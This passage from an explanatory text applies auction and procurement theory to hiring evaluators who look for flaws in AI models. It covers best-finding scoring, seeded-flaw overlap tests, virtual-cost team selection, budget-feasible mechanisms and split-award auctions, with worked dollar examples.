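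Scoring evaluators individually can work if their results are independent and only the best single finding counts, but even then average performance is a poor score. Suppose one kind of evaluator always finds a flaw worth $600,000 to fix, and another has a 10% chance of finding one worth $5 million. The second kind is worth less on average, at $500,000. But the best finding from five of them is worth $2.05 million on average, compared with $600,000 from five of the first kind. Kleinberg and Raghu therefore score each candidate by the expected best result of several independent tries. The resulting team is always within a constant factor of the best one, though the factor they prove is large, about 30.

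To measure overlap, a buyer can give every evaluator the same seeded flaws and record which ones each finds. This takes many more flaws than testing capability does, because only the flaws that A misses show what B and C would add. With ten flaws, A misses two on average, far too few to compare B and C. With 50, A misses ten on average, of which B would find about five and C about one.

### Choosing a set with virtual costs

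A buyer hiring several evaluators can still use virtual cost to choose among them, provided it knows what each possible set is worth. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) shows that the expected total payment to several sellers equals their expected total virtual cost. The buyer should therefore choose the set with the highest value minus total virtual cost. If all sets of a given size are worth the same, the best set of that size consists of the evaluators with the lowest virtual costs.

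Suppose catching every flaw is worth $2 million. Each evaluator's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $400,000, so its virtual cost is twice its cost. Evaluator A reports a cost of $80,000, B $70,000 and C $50,000. B's findings are independent of both A's and C's.

| Evaluators hired | Flaws found | Value | Total virtual cost | Virtual surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $1.60 million | $160,000 | $1.44 million |
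| A and B | 90% | $1.80 million | $300,000 | $1.50 million |
| A and C | 82% | $1.64 million | $260,000 | $1.38 million |
| B and C | 85% | $1.70 million | $240,000 | $1.46 million |
| A, B and C | 91% | $1.82 million | $400,000 | $1.42 million |

The buyer hires A and B, although C is cheaper than either and more capable than B. If A's cost were $150,000 instead, the buyer would hire B and C, even though C's cost and capability would be the same.

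*Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations* (2017) uses the same payment rule as with a single winner, so each winning evaluator receives the highest cost it could have reported and still won. Here that is $100,000 each for A and B.

With three evaluators, the buyer can compare all seven possible sets, but with 20 there are more than a million, so it may need a shortcut. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (Deng, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) turns several such shortcuts into auctions with honest bidding. One adds evaluators one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest added value minus twice its cost. The chosen set's value minus its cost is then at least half the best set's value minus the best set's full cost. In our example, that guarantees $750,000 of a possible $1.65 million.

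A fixed budget makes the problem much harder. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first offers every seller the whole budget, then lowers the offers in rounds. Each new offer depends on what the seller would add to those already chosen, and a seller that refuses an offer is permanently excluded. When extra sellers never reduce the value of a set, this method guarantees about 8.8% of the best set's value minus that set's cost. In our example, the guarantee is only $8,000. Typical results can be far better, but a buyer with three candidates should instead check every set that fits its budget.

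A government might instead approve a list of evaluators and let companies choose among them. Saban and Weintraub study public purchasing agreements of this kind in *Procurement Mechanisms for Assortments of Differentiated Products*. A longer list suits more users, but a shorter one can make suppliers compete harder on price to be included.

### Splitting one job

A buyer can also divide one job among several evaluators. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, design auctions for this purpose, mainly with blockchain networks in mind. They argue that if one supplier always wins, its rivals leave. The buyer then depends on a single firm that can raise its prices, may fail, and has little reason to become more efficient. The buyer also loses access to other specialties it might need later.

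Garimidi and colleagues' basic rule gives each supplier a share of the work proportional to 1/b^α, where b is its bid and the buyer chooses α. If α is close to zero, the shares are almost equal, and if it is very large, the lowest bidder gets nearly everything. Suppose the whole job would cost one evaluator $200,000 and another $600,000. If α = 2 and both bid their true costs, the cheaper one does 90% of the work and the other 10%, so the work costs $240,000 instead of $200,000. For n suppliers and α of at least 1, they prove that splitting raises this cost by a factor of at most 1 + (n/α)^(1/α). For two suppliers and α = 2, this bound is 2, but the actual worst case is a factor of about 1.21.

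Getting honest bids is the larger expense, because an evaluator that overstates its cost now loses only part of the work, so the buyer must pay more to discourage overstatement. With α = 1, these payments have no upper limit unless the buyer caps the bids. With α = 2 and a cap of $1 million, the buyer pays $690,000 in our example, compared with $600,000 in an ordinary second-price auction.

Garimidi and colleagues also study two simpler payment rules. In a contest, evaluators pay to enter, and the buyer divides both the work and a fixed budget in proportion to what each paid. Under the paid-as-bid rule, the buyer divides the work by the formula above and pays each evaluator its bid times its share. The table applies all these rules to the same two evaluators. The results for the contest and the paid-as-bid rule assume that the evaluators know each other's costs.

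| Rule | Cheaper evaluator's share | Cost of the work | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, one winner | 100% | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Split with honest bids, α = 2, $1 million cap | 90% | $240,000 | $690,000 |
| Contest with an $800,000 budget | 75% | $300,000 | $650,000 |
| Split, paid as bid, α = 4 | 67% | $333,000 | $857,000 |

The contest lets the buyer limit its spending, and evaluators gain nothing by entering under several names, but an evaluator that misjudges its rivals can lose money. Under the paid-as-bid rule, an evaluator that bids at least its cost cannot lose money, though in this example both evaluators bid more than $800,000.

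The value of splitting depends on whether the second evaluator would otherwise leave. In the market with costs between zero and $1 million, a buyer left with one evaluator gains $250,000 per contract instead of $417,000, so paying an extra $90,000 to keep the second could be reasonable. Garimidi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a buyer that divides work equally among several low bidders loses money at first but can do better over repeated purchases.

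Splitting a job doesn't help the buyer find more flaws in the model at hand. Suppose A tests 90% of the system and B tests the rest. If flaws are spread evenly through the system, together they find 77% of them, fewer than the 80% A would find alone. If both test the whole system, they find 90%, but the buyer has to pay for two complete evaluations.
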